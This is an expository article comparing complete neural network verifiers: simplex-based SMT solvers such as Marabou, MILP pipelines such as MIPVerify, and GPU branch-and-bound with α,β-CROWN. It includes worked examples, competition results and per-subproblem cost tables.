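# Simplex-Based SMT Verifiers Compared with MILP and GPU Bound-Propagation Verifiers

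## What a complete verifier decides, and three ways of deciding it

A neural network verifier is a program that checks whether a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a region. Testing cannot do this, because a region of continuous inputs contains infinitely many points and a test visits finitely many. Untested inputs matter because minor, sometimes imperceptible changes to an input can change a network's output significantly (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*), and such changes can come from an attacker or from chance. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no input in the region breaks the requirement or returns an input that does.

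### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network f, a region X of inputs, and a set V of outputs that would count as violations. The verifier decides whether some x in X has f(x) in V. It answers SAT (satisfiable) if such an x exists, and returns x as a counterexample. Because the query describes a failure, UNSAT is the reassuring answer: no such x exists, so the requirement holds throughout X. Brix and colleagues start from the requirement that every input meeting a pre-condition gives an output meeting a post-condition, and negate it to obtain the query.

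ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the field's best-known example. Its designers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to verify a prototype in *Reluplex*. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" (hold the present course) and a weak or strong turn to either side. The advisory with the lowest score is the one to follow.

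One requirement concerns head-on encounters. X holds every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft, with the intruder moving at 960 feet per second or more and the aircraft at 980 or more. V holds every output in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which makes it the system's advice. A SAT answer would be a specific encounter in which the system gives that advice. Katz and colleagues obtained UNSAT on all 42 networks on which they ran this query.

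For an image classifier with pixel values from 0 to 1, X holds every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small ε. V holds every output in which a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. UNSAT means that every image in X keeps the right label, a property called local robustness. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ran such queries on a classifier of handwritten digits with ε = 0.1. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest.

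An aircraft query has five input dimensions and a region that can be very wide, while an image query has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a region that is narrow in each one.

### Why ReLU networks lead to case splitting

Each neuron in a feed-forward network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, then applies an activation function to the result. The activation functions make verification hard. Without them, the whole network would be one linear map, and a query with linear constraints on inputs and outputs would be a linear program, solvable in polynomial time.

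The most common of them in this literature is the ReLU, max(0, z), which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. It is linear on each side of zero. Suppose the verifier has computed bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on a neuron's input that hold for every x in X. If l ≥ 0, the neuron always passes its input through, and Tjeng and colleagues call it stably active. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero and is stably inactive. In both cases the verifier can replace the ReLU with a linear function without losing precision. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier may have to split the query in two. One copy adds the constraint z ≥ 0 and replaces the ReLU with z, and the other adds z ≤ 0 and replaces the ReLU with 0. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, each of them an ordinary linear program.

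In a toy example, a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden ReLUs, which receive x and −x. Its output y is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so y = |x|. The query is whether y can reach 1.5. Both neurons are unstable, which gives four combinations of active and inactive states, but splitting on the first neuron also settles the second. When x ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 1. When x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The verifier therefore needs to check only two cases to return UNSAT.

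Real queries behave in much the same way, which is why verification is possible. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible activation patterns, yet Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed all the others. Tjeng and colleagues attribute their success on larger image classifiers partly to the large fraction of neurons that are stable over a small region and so never need a split.

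Katz and colleagues stated that deciding these queries is NP-complete, which means that no known complete verifier, whatever its design or hardware, avoids exponential time on every instance. Their proof had gaps in both directions, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired. That paper also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, but becomes solvable in polynomial time once the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs rather than from depth.

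### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Many verifiers avoid case splitting. They enclose the set of outputs the network can produce in a larger set that is easier to describe, and check whether the larger set overlaps V. If it does not, the requirement holds. If it does, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only outputs that the network cannot produce. These verifiers are incomplete, meaning that they can prove UNSAT for some queries but must leave the others open.

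How much searching remains depends on how tight the approximation is. In the toy network, the crudest approximation treats the two hidden neurons separately. Each outputs something between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which leaves the query about 1.5 open. A better approximation draws a straight line above each ReLU over its input range. These lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When they are added, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1, which settles the query without any splits.

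A complete verifier can be built by adding a search to an incomplete one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe this scheme, called branch and bound, in *Beta-CROWN*. The verifier computes a bound for the query. If the bound does not settle the query, the verifier splits an unstable neuron into its two linear cases and bounds each separately, repeating until no case is left open. The method is complete because splitting can continue until every unstable neuron is fixed to one case, which leaves a linear problem. However, if the bounds ignore the constraints from earlier splits, the verifier may not detect that a combination of cases is impossible, and may fail to close a case that contains no inputs. Wang and colleagues set out to remove this problem.

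Adversarial attacks have the opposite limitation. An attack searches X for a violating input, usually by following the network's gradients. Finding one proves that the answer is SAT, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists, because the attack may have missed it.

Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit resolves only a fraction of its queries, as an incomplete one does, but that its users can raise the fraction by waiting longer. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, which most of these tools give up for speed.

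### Three families of complete verifier

Tjeng and colleagues reported in 2017 that complete verifiers typically used either SMT solvers or mixed-integer programming. Branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs) has since become a third approach.

**SMT solvers with a simplex core.** A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides logical combinations of arithmetic constraints by pairing a search over cases with a solver for the arithmetic. In Reluplex, the arithmetic solver is an extended version of simplex, the classical algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex takes a list of linear constraints and one ReLU constraint per neuron, and runs on a CPU. Its successor, Marabou, began as a rewrite of Reluplex from scratch. Marabou accepts networks in ONNX, a common exchange format, and properties either in the VNN-LIB text format or as constraints written in Python (Wu, Isac and colleagues,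 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). It can spread a query over several CPU threads. It returns either a satisfying assignment, which gives the counterexample, or UNSAT, which it can back with a proof certificate on request. A newer procedure, DeepSoI, has replaced the original Reluplex steps as the default. DeepSoI needs a solver for linear programs at each point of the search, which can be Marabou's own simplex engine or an external commercial one.

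**Pipelines built on mixed-integer programming.** A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, takes in a classifier, an image with its correct class, and a perturbation size ε. It first computes lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the input of every neuron. It starts with quick interval arithmetic and uses slower linear programs only where a better bound might show that the neuron is stable. Every neuron that stays unstable receives a 0/1 variable a, and four inequalities tie the neuron's output y to its input z: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes MIPVerify as a Julia program that calls Gurobi, a commercial general-purpose optimiser, to do the search. The original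 experiments ran on eight CPUs with 8 gigabytes of memory. MIPVerify returns an adversarial example or reports that the program has no solution, which means that the classifier is robust around that image. It can also look for the closest adversarial example and return its distance.

**Branch and bound on a GPU.** The leading example is α,β-CROWN, which a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign maintains. It takes a computation graph, which is any function composed of operations the tool supports, along with constraints on the inputs and outputs. In their tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the function in PyTorch and show that it can combine a controller, a model of the machine under control and a stability condition. The tool computes a linear lower bound on the function over a box of inputs. If the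 minimum of that bound is positive, the box contains no violations. Otherwise the tool splits the problem and tries again, processing tens of thousands of subproblems on the GPU at once. The result is "verified" (UNSAT), "falsified" (SAT) or "unknown". MathWorks, which offers a MATLAB interface to the tool, specifies that the underlying β-CROWN method is complete for networks whose only non-linear parts are piecewise linear, such as ReLUs.

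These labels describe each tool's main method, but the tools also borrow from one another. Marabou has an optional mode that tightens the bounds and then passes the whole query to Gurobi. In a description reprinted in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the α,β-CROWN team reports using a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks. Running α,β-CROWN on some of the competition's benchmarks requires a Gurobi licence.

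### Four measures

Speed is the time a verifier takes to reach SAT or UNSAT on a given query. It depends on the machine, and GPUs and CPUs are not directly comparable, so the organisers of the annual competition let each team choose among cloud machines of equal price, as Ladner and colleagues explain.

Scale is the size of problem that a verifier can finish within a reasonable time limit. It is usually given as the number of neurons in the network, but the number of unstable neurons is a better measure, and that also depends on the input region. Reluplex failed to solve one ACAS Xu query on a network of only 300 ReLUs, where the input region covered almost the full range of the inputs.

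A tool's expressiveness is the range of queries it accepts. Local robustness around one image is easy to state. Katz and colleagues also considered global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs to give similar outputs. This needs two copies of the network in one query. Other requirements involve activation functions that are not piecewise linear, or constraints that relate inputs to outputs.

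The last measure is trust in the answer, which is easier to establish for SAT than for UNSAT. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample, although Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change the result when the input lies very close to the boundary of a violation. An UNSAT answer comes with no input to run, so its user must rely on the verifier's code and arithmetic unless the tool also supplies a proof that a separate program can check. Katz and colleagues report that Reluplex used floating-point numbers for speed and corrected the accumulated error whenever it grew too large. They say this safeguard raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

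## Three views on whether simplex-based SMT solvers still have a place

Researchers disagree about whether simplex-based SMT solvers are still worth running now that α,β-CROWN leads the annual competition. Some treat GPU bound propagation as the default for any query. Others keep the SMT solver for questions and guarantees they think GPU tools do not offer. A third group rejects the idea of a default. Most of these researchers build one of the tools being compared, so it helps to know whose work each argument favours.

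### The case for GPU bound propagation as the default

Many earlier verifiers solved a linear program for each subproblem, which gave good bounds slowly, while faster methods ignored the constraints from earlier splits. Wang and colleagues claim that their method, β-CROWN, removes this trade-off. It attaches an adjustable multiplier to each split constraint and includes the multipliers in the backward pass that computes the bound. They show that this is equivalent to solving the linear program with the split constraints, and they report that it runs significantly faster than LP solvers.

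The β-CROWN paper also claims that its bounds can be tighter than those of a typical LP verifier. The relaxation of a ReLU depends on the bounds l and u on its input, and LP verifiers usually keep these fixed for hidden neurons. β-CROWN can keep improving them while it improves the final bound. If both claims hold, a simplex solver spends longer on each subproblem without getting a better bound.

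In 2021 Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they had covered only ReLU networks and tested only the robustness of image classifiers. The α,β-CROWN team has since moved past both limits. The team lists recurrent networks and Transformers among the architectures it supports, along with sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric non-linearities, in a description reprinted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

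The competition's organisers have made a similar judgement. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) write in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the strongest entrants appear to be converging on branch and bound with linear bounds propagated on a GPU, and Kaulen and colleagues repeat the sentence a year later. The judgement carries weight because Haoze Wu, first author of the Marabou 2.0 paper, co-wrote both reports, and the 2025 authors include developers of four other rival tools. But it is hedged, and in 2024 it described the winner better than the other entrants, since the tools in second to fifth place all ran on machines without a GPU.

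Commercial software shows a sign of the same preference. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example for an interface added to MATLAB in release R2026a. It applies the GPU tool to the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to verify.

### The case for SMT solvers

Wu and colleagues describe Marabou's performance as on a par with the state of the art, citing its second place in the 2023 competition, although it does not appear in the 2025 ranking. Their main argument is about the kinds of queries a user can pose.

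Marabou works on a set of constraints over variables, and loading a network file is only one way to supply them. The user can constrain any variable, including the input of a hidden neuron, and can load several networks and tie the outputs of one to the inputs of another. Wu and colleagues give the example of checking whether a robot can get stuck in a loop. The user encodes k copies of the robot's control network, one per time step, adds the rule for how each state leads to the next, and requires the last state to equal the first. They report that Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based searches found none, and that real robots have gotten stuck in such loops.

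Vehicle, a language for stating properties of larger systems that contain neural networks, uses Marabou as its default verifier. Wu and colleagues attribute the choice to Marabou's syntax, which they call "richer and more flexible than available in other, more specialized neural network verifiers". Three of Vehicle's designers also co-wrote the Marabou paper, so the choice is not an independent endorsement.

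An SMT solver also handles its constraints together. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two outputs, y₁ = x and y₂ = 1 − x, and a violation requires both outputs to be at least 0.6. Each output can reach 0.6 on its own, so bounding them one at a time doesn't settle the query. A simplex solver combines the two requirements into y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.2, which is impossible because y₁ + y₂ is always 1, so it returns UNSAT without any split.

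The same example shows why such solvers are well suited to producing proofs. "Add the two requirements, each with weight 1" is a complete proof, and anyone can check it with one addition. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist for every contradictory set of linear constraints. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to record these weights. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) explains that each closed case in the search corresponds to an UNSAT result from simplex, so the proof can follow the tree the solver has already built.

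Wu and colleagues note that developers of SAT and SMT solvers commonly use proof certificates to make their solvers more reliable. The competition's organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, name compulsory UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal. However, when Wu and colleagues described Marabou 2.0, its proof mode worked with only some of the tool's features, and not with its parallel mode. A user who wants a certificate may therefore have to give up some speed, or some of the expressiveness that is the other argument for simplex-based solvers.

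### The case for mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming has few advocates in this dispute, but developers on both sides use it. One attraction is that mature general-purpose optimisers such as Gurobi come with simplification steps, branching rules and cutting planes that a verification team does not have to write. Cutting planes are extra linear inequalities that tighten the relaxation without removing any true solution. The α,β-CROWN team built versions of them into its own tool.

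MILP solvers can also minimise distance directly. MIPVerify searches for the closest adversarial example in a single optimisation, whereas an SMT solver only decides whether one exists within a chosen ε, so it would need a series of queries to approximate the distance.

Mixed-integer solving works best on small networks, because the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can double with each unstable ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team uses it on small networks after tightening the neuron bounds with its own method. Wu and colleagues support Marabou's optional Gurobi mode by citing evidence that Gurobi and Marabou's own search can be complementary. For large networks, the α,β-CROWN team has been moving away from mixed-integer solvers. In 2024 it added a technique that derives cutting planes from subproblems it has already verified, and it listed independence from external mixed-integer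 solvers as one of the technique's advantages.

### The case for choosing by problem

König (2025) argues against looking for a single best tool in the doctoral thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. One chapter, "Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification", compares eight complete verifiers on the local robustness of image classifiers and concludes that the leading ones "strongly complement rather than consistently dominate each other".

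A verifier that ranks low overall can still solve queries that the leader misses. If one verifier solves 90 of 100 queries and another solves 50, including 8 of the 10 that the first missed, running both solves 98. König calls those 8 queries the weaker tool's marginal contribution. On ReLU networks for handwritten digits, Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of any tool, including GPU tools, across the full range of perturbation sizes and after an adjustment for hardware price. On networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its contribution rounded to zero. König's evidence therefore supports a place for Marabou only on some problems.

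König also questions whether the competition reflects a typical user's position. Entrants see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them, while a practitioner usually runs a tool on its default settings and cannot fix it when it rejects a layer. Hardware also matters, because a CPU verifier can run a separate query on each core, while a GPU verifier uses the whole device for one query at a time. Running several tools need not take more time either. In two tests, splitting the time equally between a pair of CPU verifiers solved more queries than giving all of it to either one.

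Some of König's own results favour the GPU tools. They were often the most cost-efficient choice even after the price adjustment, and in data from the 2022 competition α,β-CROWN dominated the other GPU entries. König attributes the difference between the competition and thesis results mainly to the thesis's larger and more varied set of networks. Tuning by the entrants could also explain part of it. Even in the competition data, Marabou solved several queries on convolutional networks that α,β-CROWN did not.

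### Where the views part

Advocates of GPU tools and of SMT solvers disagree about whether to solve many quick subproblems or fewer slow ones. In the example with y₁ = x and y₂ = 1 − x, a tool that bounds each output separately can settle the query by splitting the input range at 0.5. Below 0.5 the first output is too small for a violation, and above 0.5 the second is. The tool solves two quick subproblems instead of one slow one, and GPU advocates argue that this approach also saves time on large networks. Marabou's developers are trying to reduce the number of subproblems by adding clause learning, which records why a combination of cases failed so that the search can skip others that would fail for the same reason. They also accept part of the argument for GPUs. Marabou already runs bound propagation at every new point in the search, and Wu and colleagues plan to move that step to a GPU.

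The views also concern different networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that the competition's benchmarks have grown in scale, diversity and complexity, which favours tools that can process many subproblems quickly. A network that steers a machine may be far smaller. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, have 300 ReLUs each, and a linear program of that size takes little compute to solve. König's results on handwritten digits suggest that a simplex-based solver can still add something on networks of modest size, though MathWorks' example shows that GPU tools are also competitive at those sizes.

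The value of a richer query language depends on whether users can rewrite their queries for GPU tools. König holds that most verification tasks can be translated into local robustness queries, and the competition offers some support for this. The Marabou team contributed a benchmark in which one network distorts an image and a second classifies the result, and it joined the two into a single network that other tools could read. Another benchmark, on safety certificates for controllers, merges the controller, the model of the machine and the safety constraints in the same way. Its proposers point out that this takes a conversion step, and someone has to do that conversion and make sure it preserves the meaning of the query. The robot loop would be awkward even after conversion, because "the last state equals the first" becomes a condition that several outputs are zero at once, and bounds on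 one output at a time are weak for such conditions.

Proofs don't depend on simplex itself, because a checker needs only the weights that combine the constraints into a bound, whichever algorithm found them. The multipliers in β-CROWN also combine constraints this way, so a GPU tool could in principle supply a similar record. The difficulty is how much it would have to store. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A tool that gains its speed by closing very many cases, each with little computation, would therefore have a lot to record. Work on the problem has nevertheless begun outside Marabou. Kaulen and colleagues cite a paper on proofs by the developers of NeuralSAT, a GPU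 tool that combines an SMT-style search with approximations of the network.

Finally, the views differ on whether SMT answers are more exact. In theory, Marabou's procedure is sound and complete, but so is branch and bound with β-CROWN, and rounding can affect both. Isac and colleagues found that some of Marabou's certificates were incorrect, although the corresponding UNSAT answers were correct. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's competition entry gave unsound results on a benchmark of vision transformers. Brix, Bak and colleagues print the Marabou team's explanation that Marabou had passed those queries to Gurobi, which could return "infeasible" where counterexamples were expected. Results can also depend on hardware, as the organisers of the 2025 competition found when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. PyRAT, a verifier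 from the French research institute CEA-List, does not use simplex to guard against rounding errors. It pushes whole sets of values through the network, and its developers claim that the bounds remain sound under floating-point rounding.

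## Why GPU bound propagation gets through subproblems faster than simplex

The choice between many quick subproblems and fewer slow ones depends on how long a verifier takes to bound each subproblem and how many subproblems it needs at that level of precision. A network with two ReLUs is small enough to work out both by hand.

### One query worked by hand

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its two hidden neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and output h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂), and the network outputs y = h₁ + h₂. The requirement is y < 2.5, so the verifier must check whether y can reach 2.5. It never exceeds 2, because y equals 2x₁ when both neurons are active and x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ when only one is.

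Interval arithmetic gives the quickest bound. Each z is between −2 and 2, so each h is at most 2 and y is at most 4, which is not tight enough to decide the query.

The triangle relaxation is tighter. It replaces an unstable ReLU with three linear constraints: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and an upper bound that joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph between l and u. Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper bound is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the upper bounds of both neurons gives y ≤ z₁/2 + z₂/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This doesn't settle the query, so the verifier has to split.

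If the first neuron is inactive, h₁ = 0 and y ≤ z₂/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this case is closed. If the first neuron is active, h₁ = z₁ and y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still be 3, so the verifier splits the second neuron within this case. If the second neuron is inactive, y = z₁, and if it is active, y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. Both are at most 2, so all three cases are closed and the query is settled. The verifier bounded five subproblems in total, including the two it had to split.

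A MILP solver instead describes the same neuron with a 0/1 variable a, as MIPVerify does. This is called the big-M encoding, after the large constants that switch constraints on and off. For each neuron here, the constraints are h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2(1 − a). The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. Adding the last two inequalities cancels a and leaves 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1, which is the triangle's upper bound. Setting a = h/2 satisfies both inequalities at every point of the triangle, so the relaxed encoding allows exactly the triangle. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives the same step for general l and u.

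Branching on a also splits the neuron, because each value of a fixes it in one of its two states. All three methods can therefore search the same tree of five subproblems and obtain the same bounds. Real tools choose different neurons to split and add their own refinements, but the basic difference between them is the work they do at each subproblem.

### What one subproblem costs

A simplex-based solver adds the violation, y ≥ 2.5, to the constraints and looks for values that satisfy all the linear ones. It keeps the constraints in a tableau, a set of equations that express some variables in terms of the others. When a variable on the left of an equation breaks one of its limits, the solver performs a pivot, which swaps that variable with one on the right and rewrites the equations.

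On the unsplit query, one possible run starts with every variable at zero and takes four pivots. It ends at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 1, where every linear constraint holds and y = 2.5. But z₁ is 1 at that point, so the real ReLU would output 1 and not 1.5. The solver now splits the first neuron. (Reluplex would first try to repair the neuron with further pivots, and would split only after repeated failures.)

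In the active case the solver adds h₁ = z₁ and continues from the tableau it already has, which is called a warm start. Warm starts suit case splitting because a split changes only a few limits and the old solution is often nearly right. One more pivot moves x₂ to 1, which makes h₁ and z₁ both 2 and leaves h₂ at 0.5. The first neuron is now right, but the second is wrong because z₂ is 0, so h₂ should also be 0. The remaining cases end in contradictions. With both neurons active, for example, the constraints combine into y = 2x₁, and y cannot reach 2.5 while x₁ is at most 1.

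Warm starts reduce the number of pivots, but the pivots are still hard to run in parallel. Each pivot depends on the result of the one before, and two subproblems usually need different pivots, so a GPU cannot apply one instruction to thousands of subproblems at once. The natural way to parallelise simplex is to give whole subproblems to separate CPU cores. Marabou does this with a scheme called Split-and-Conquer, which its developers describe in the competition report by Brix and colleagues. On the largest CPU machine the competition offered, this allows at most 64 threads.

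A MILP solver also solves a linear program at each subproblem, and does extra work to make that program smaller or tighter. Presolve removes redundant variables and constraints before the solver starts. Cutting planes can save a great deal of splitting. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so z₁ is at most 1 + x₂. Since 1 + x₂ is never negative, h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ as well. Similarly, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which settles the query without splitting. The triangle relaxation doesn't give this bound because it uses only z₁ and z₂, not how each depends on the separate inputs. A general-purpose solver may or may not find these particular cuts, and it spends time looking for them either way.

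Bound propagation avoids solving a linear program. CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on, starts from the output and replaces each ReLU with one straight line. It uses the triangle's ceiling where a larger h would raise y. For the unsplit query, this gives y ≤ z₁/2 + z₂/2 + 2. CROWN then substitutes the formulas for z₁ and z₂, which is a multiplication by the network's weight matrix, and gets y ≤ x₁ + 2. The maximum of a linear function over a box centred on zero is its constant plus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, each multiplied by half the box's width in that direction. The upper bound on y is therefore 2 + 1 = 3.

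The other subproblems need the same calculation with different numbers:

| Subproblem | Slopes for z₁ and z₂ | Constant | Bound as a function of the inputs | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | ½, ½ | 2 | x₁ + 2 | 3 |
| First inactive | 0, ½ | 1 | ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 | 2 |
| First active | 1, ½ | 1 | 1½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1 | 3 |
| First active, second inactive | 1, 0 | 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Both active | 1, 1 | 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |

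Every subproblem uses the same weight matrices, and only the slopes and constants change. A GPU can therefore stack thousands of subproblems as rows and compute all their bounds with one matrix product per layer. For a single output, the pass takes about as many multiplications per subproblem as running the network once on one input.

The GPU's memory limits how many subproblems fit in a batch. Wang and colleagues used a card with 24 gigabytes and processed 1,024 subproblems at a time on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, but could fit only 8 on a residual network. Larger networks therefore reduce the parallelism, although they also make each linear program slower to solve.

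### How α-CROWN and β-CROWN tighten the cheap bounds

In the example, bound propagation gives bounds as tight as those of the linear program. A second function shows why this isn't always so. Let y = z − 2·max(0, z), where z = x₁ + x₂ as before. This equals −|z|, so its true maximum is 0.

Here a larger ReLU output lowers y, so an upper bound on y needs a lower bound on the ReLU. Any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid because it never rises above the ReLU. Substituting it gives y ≤ (1 − 2α)z, which is at most 2·|1 − 2α|. This bound is 2 when α is 0 or 1, and 0 when α is ½. The best α depends on the rest of the network, so the verifier improves it by gradient steps, a method called α-CROWN. It computes the gradients with the same software used to train neural networks.

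Splitting creates a different problem, because the backward pass drops the split condition. Suppose the verifier splits this neuron and bounds the inactive case, where z ≤ 0 and y = z. The backward pass turns y into x₁ + x₂ and maximises it over the whole input box, which gives 2. This is worse than the 0 that α = ½ gave before the split. The maximum is at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where z = 2, which violates z ≤ 0.

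β-CROWN puts the condition back as a penalty term. In the inactive case −z is never negative, so adding −βz to y, with any β ≥ 0, can only raise y or leave it unchanged. An upper bound on y − βz is therefore also an upper bound on y. Since y − βz = (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂), its maximum over the box is 2·|1 − β|. With β = 0 this is the old bound of 2, and with β = 1 it is exactly 0. In the active case the condition is z ≥ 0, so the verifier adds +βz instead.

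Wang and colleagues state the general result for lower bounds. They write the requirement as f(x) > 0, which in the first example means f = 2.5 − y. For a subproblem with input region X and a set Z of split conditions, they prove that

min over x in X that satisfy Z of f(x) ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x in X of (a + Pβ)ᵀx + qᵀβ + c.

The vector a and the number c are the coefficients and constant that CROWN computes for this subproblem. β has one entry for each split neuron. P and q contain each split condition's contribution after the backward pass has carried it to the inputs. If X is a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε in every coordinate, the inner minimum is (a + Pβ)ᵀx₀ + qᵀβ + c − ε·‖a + Pβ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the inactive case above, with f = −y, this formula gives −2·|1 − β|, which matches the hand calculation.

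The bound is sound for every β ≥ 0 for the same reason as in the example. At each input that satisfies the splits, the added terms are zero or negative, so the new function never exceeds f there. Its minimum over the larger region X, which ignores the splits, is therefore no higher than f's minimum over the inputs that satisfy them. This means the verifier can stop improving β at any time and keep a valid bound. Wang and colleagues took 20 gradient steps per bound. A poor β makes the bound looser and may require extra splits, but it can't make the answer wrong except through rounding.

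The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible combinations of cases. If two splits require x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ −0.5, the penalty terms β(0.5 − x) and β(x + 0.5) add up to β for every x. The lower bound on f then rises without limit as β grows, and the verifier can close the case as soon as the bound passes zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 20 steps may not detect every such case. They guarantee completeness by optimising β fully once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, though they report that most runs finish or time out long before that point.

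### Tight bounds against fast bounds

Solving a linear program gives the best bound that the triangle relaxation allows. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN matches this bound if α and β are optimal and both methods use the same bounds l and u on the hidden neurons. With a fixed number of gradient steps, β-CROWN may return a looser bound.

The other advantage claimed for β-CROWN is that it can improve l and u during the search. This requires separate α and β values for the hidden neurons and was too slow to repeat at every subproblem, so in their main experiments Wang and colleagues computed the hidden bounds once at the start. After each split, they updated only the bounds of the neurons they had split. The bounds were looser, but the verifier could visit many more subproblems, which saved time overall for most of their networks. The claimed advantage over linear programs therefore comes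 largely from the better hidden bounds computed at the start.

Imperfect optimisation left only a small gap in tests that compared α-CROWN with a linear program on seven image classifiers. Both methods used the same hidden-layer bounds and no splits, and they proved robustness for the same share of images on every network. α-CROWN took between 1.6 and 5.5 seconds per image, while the linear program took between 40 and 1,451 seconds. The bounds themselves may still have differed, but not by enough to change the share of images proved robust.

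The 2021 paper also compares β-CROWN with BaBSR, an older verifier that solves a linear program for each subproblem. On the smallest of three CIFAR-10 networks, BaBSR averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds, or one every 2.3 seconds. A version of β-CROWN that uses BaBSR's rule for choosing neurons averaged about 510,000 branches in 226 seconds, or roughly 2,250 per second, which is more than 5,000 times BaBSR's rate. This comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues took BaBSR's results from its developers and did not run both tools on the same machine. On the deepest network, where β-CROWN needed only about 205 branches on average, its rate fell to around 33 per second, probably because so few subproblems leave most of a batch empty.

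Only part of this speed comes from the GPU. Wang and colleagues found that β-CROWN still performed well on a single CPU core, so replacing the linear program with a few matrix products helps even without parallel hardware. Running β-CROWN on the GPU made it at least twice as fast on these small networks, and they expect a larger gain on bigger ones.

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues measured more directly how much computation a linear program takes. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, uses the linear constraints that the search has already produced to tighten the bounds of hidden neurons, a step that had required too much computation for β-CROWN. Each tightening is a small linear program that minimises a linear function over a box, subject to constraints from earlier splits or from the output. With one constraint, the bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of a single multiplier, so the verifier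 can find the best multiplier exactly by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

They then replaced this step with Gurobi's simplex solver on one hard ACAS Xu query and compared the results over 30 million calls:

| Method | Average time | Mean error in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier method on the GPU | 0.0028 s | 0.00085 |
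| Simplex, stopped after 1 iteration | 2.08 s | 0.401 |
| Simplex, stopped after 10 iterations | 2.47 s | 0.0007 |
| Simplex, run to the end | 2.50 s | 0 |

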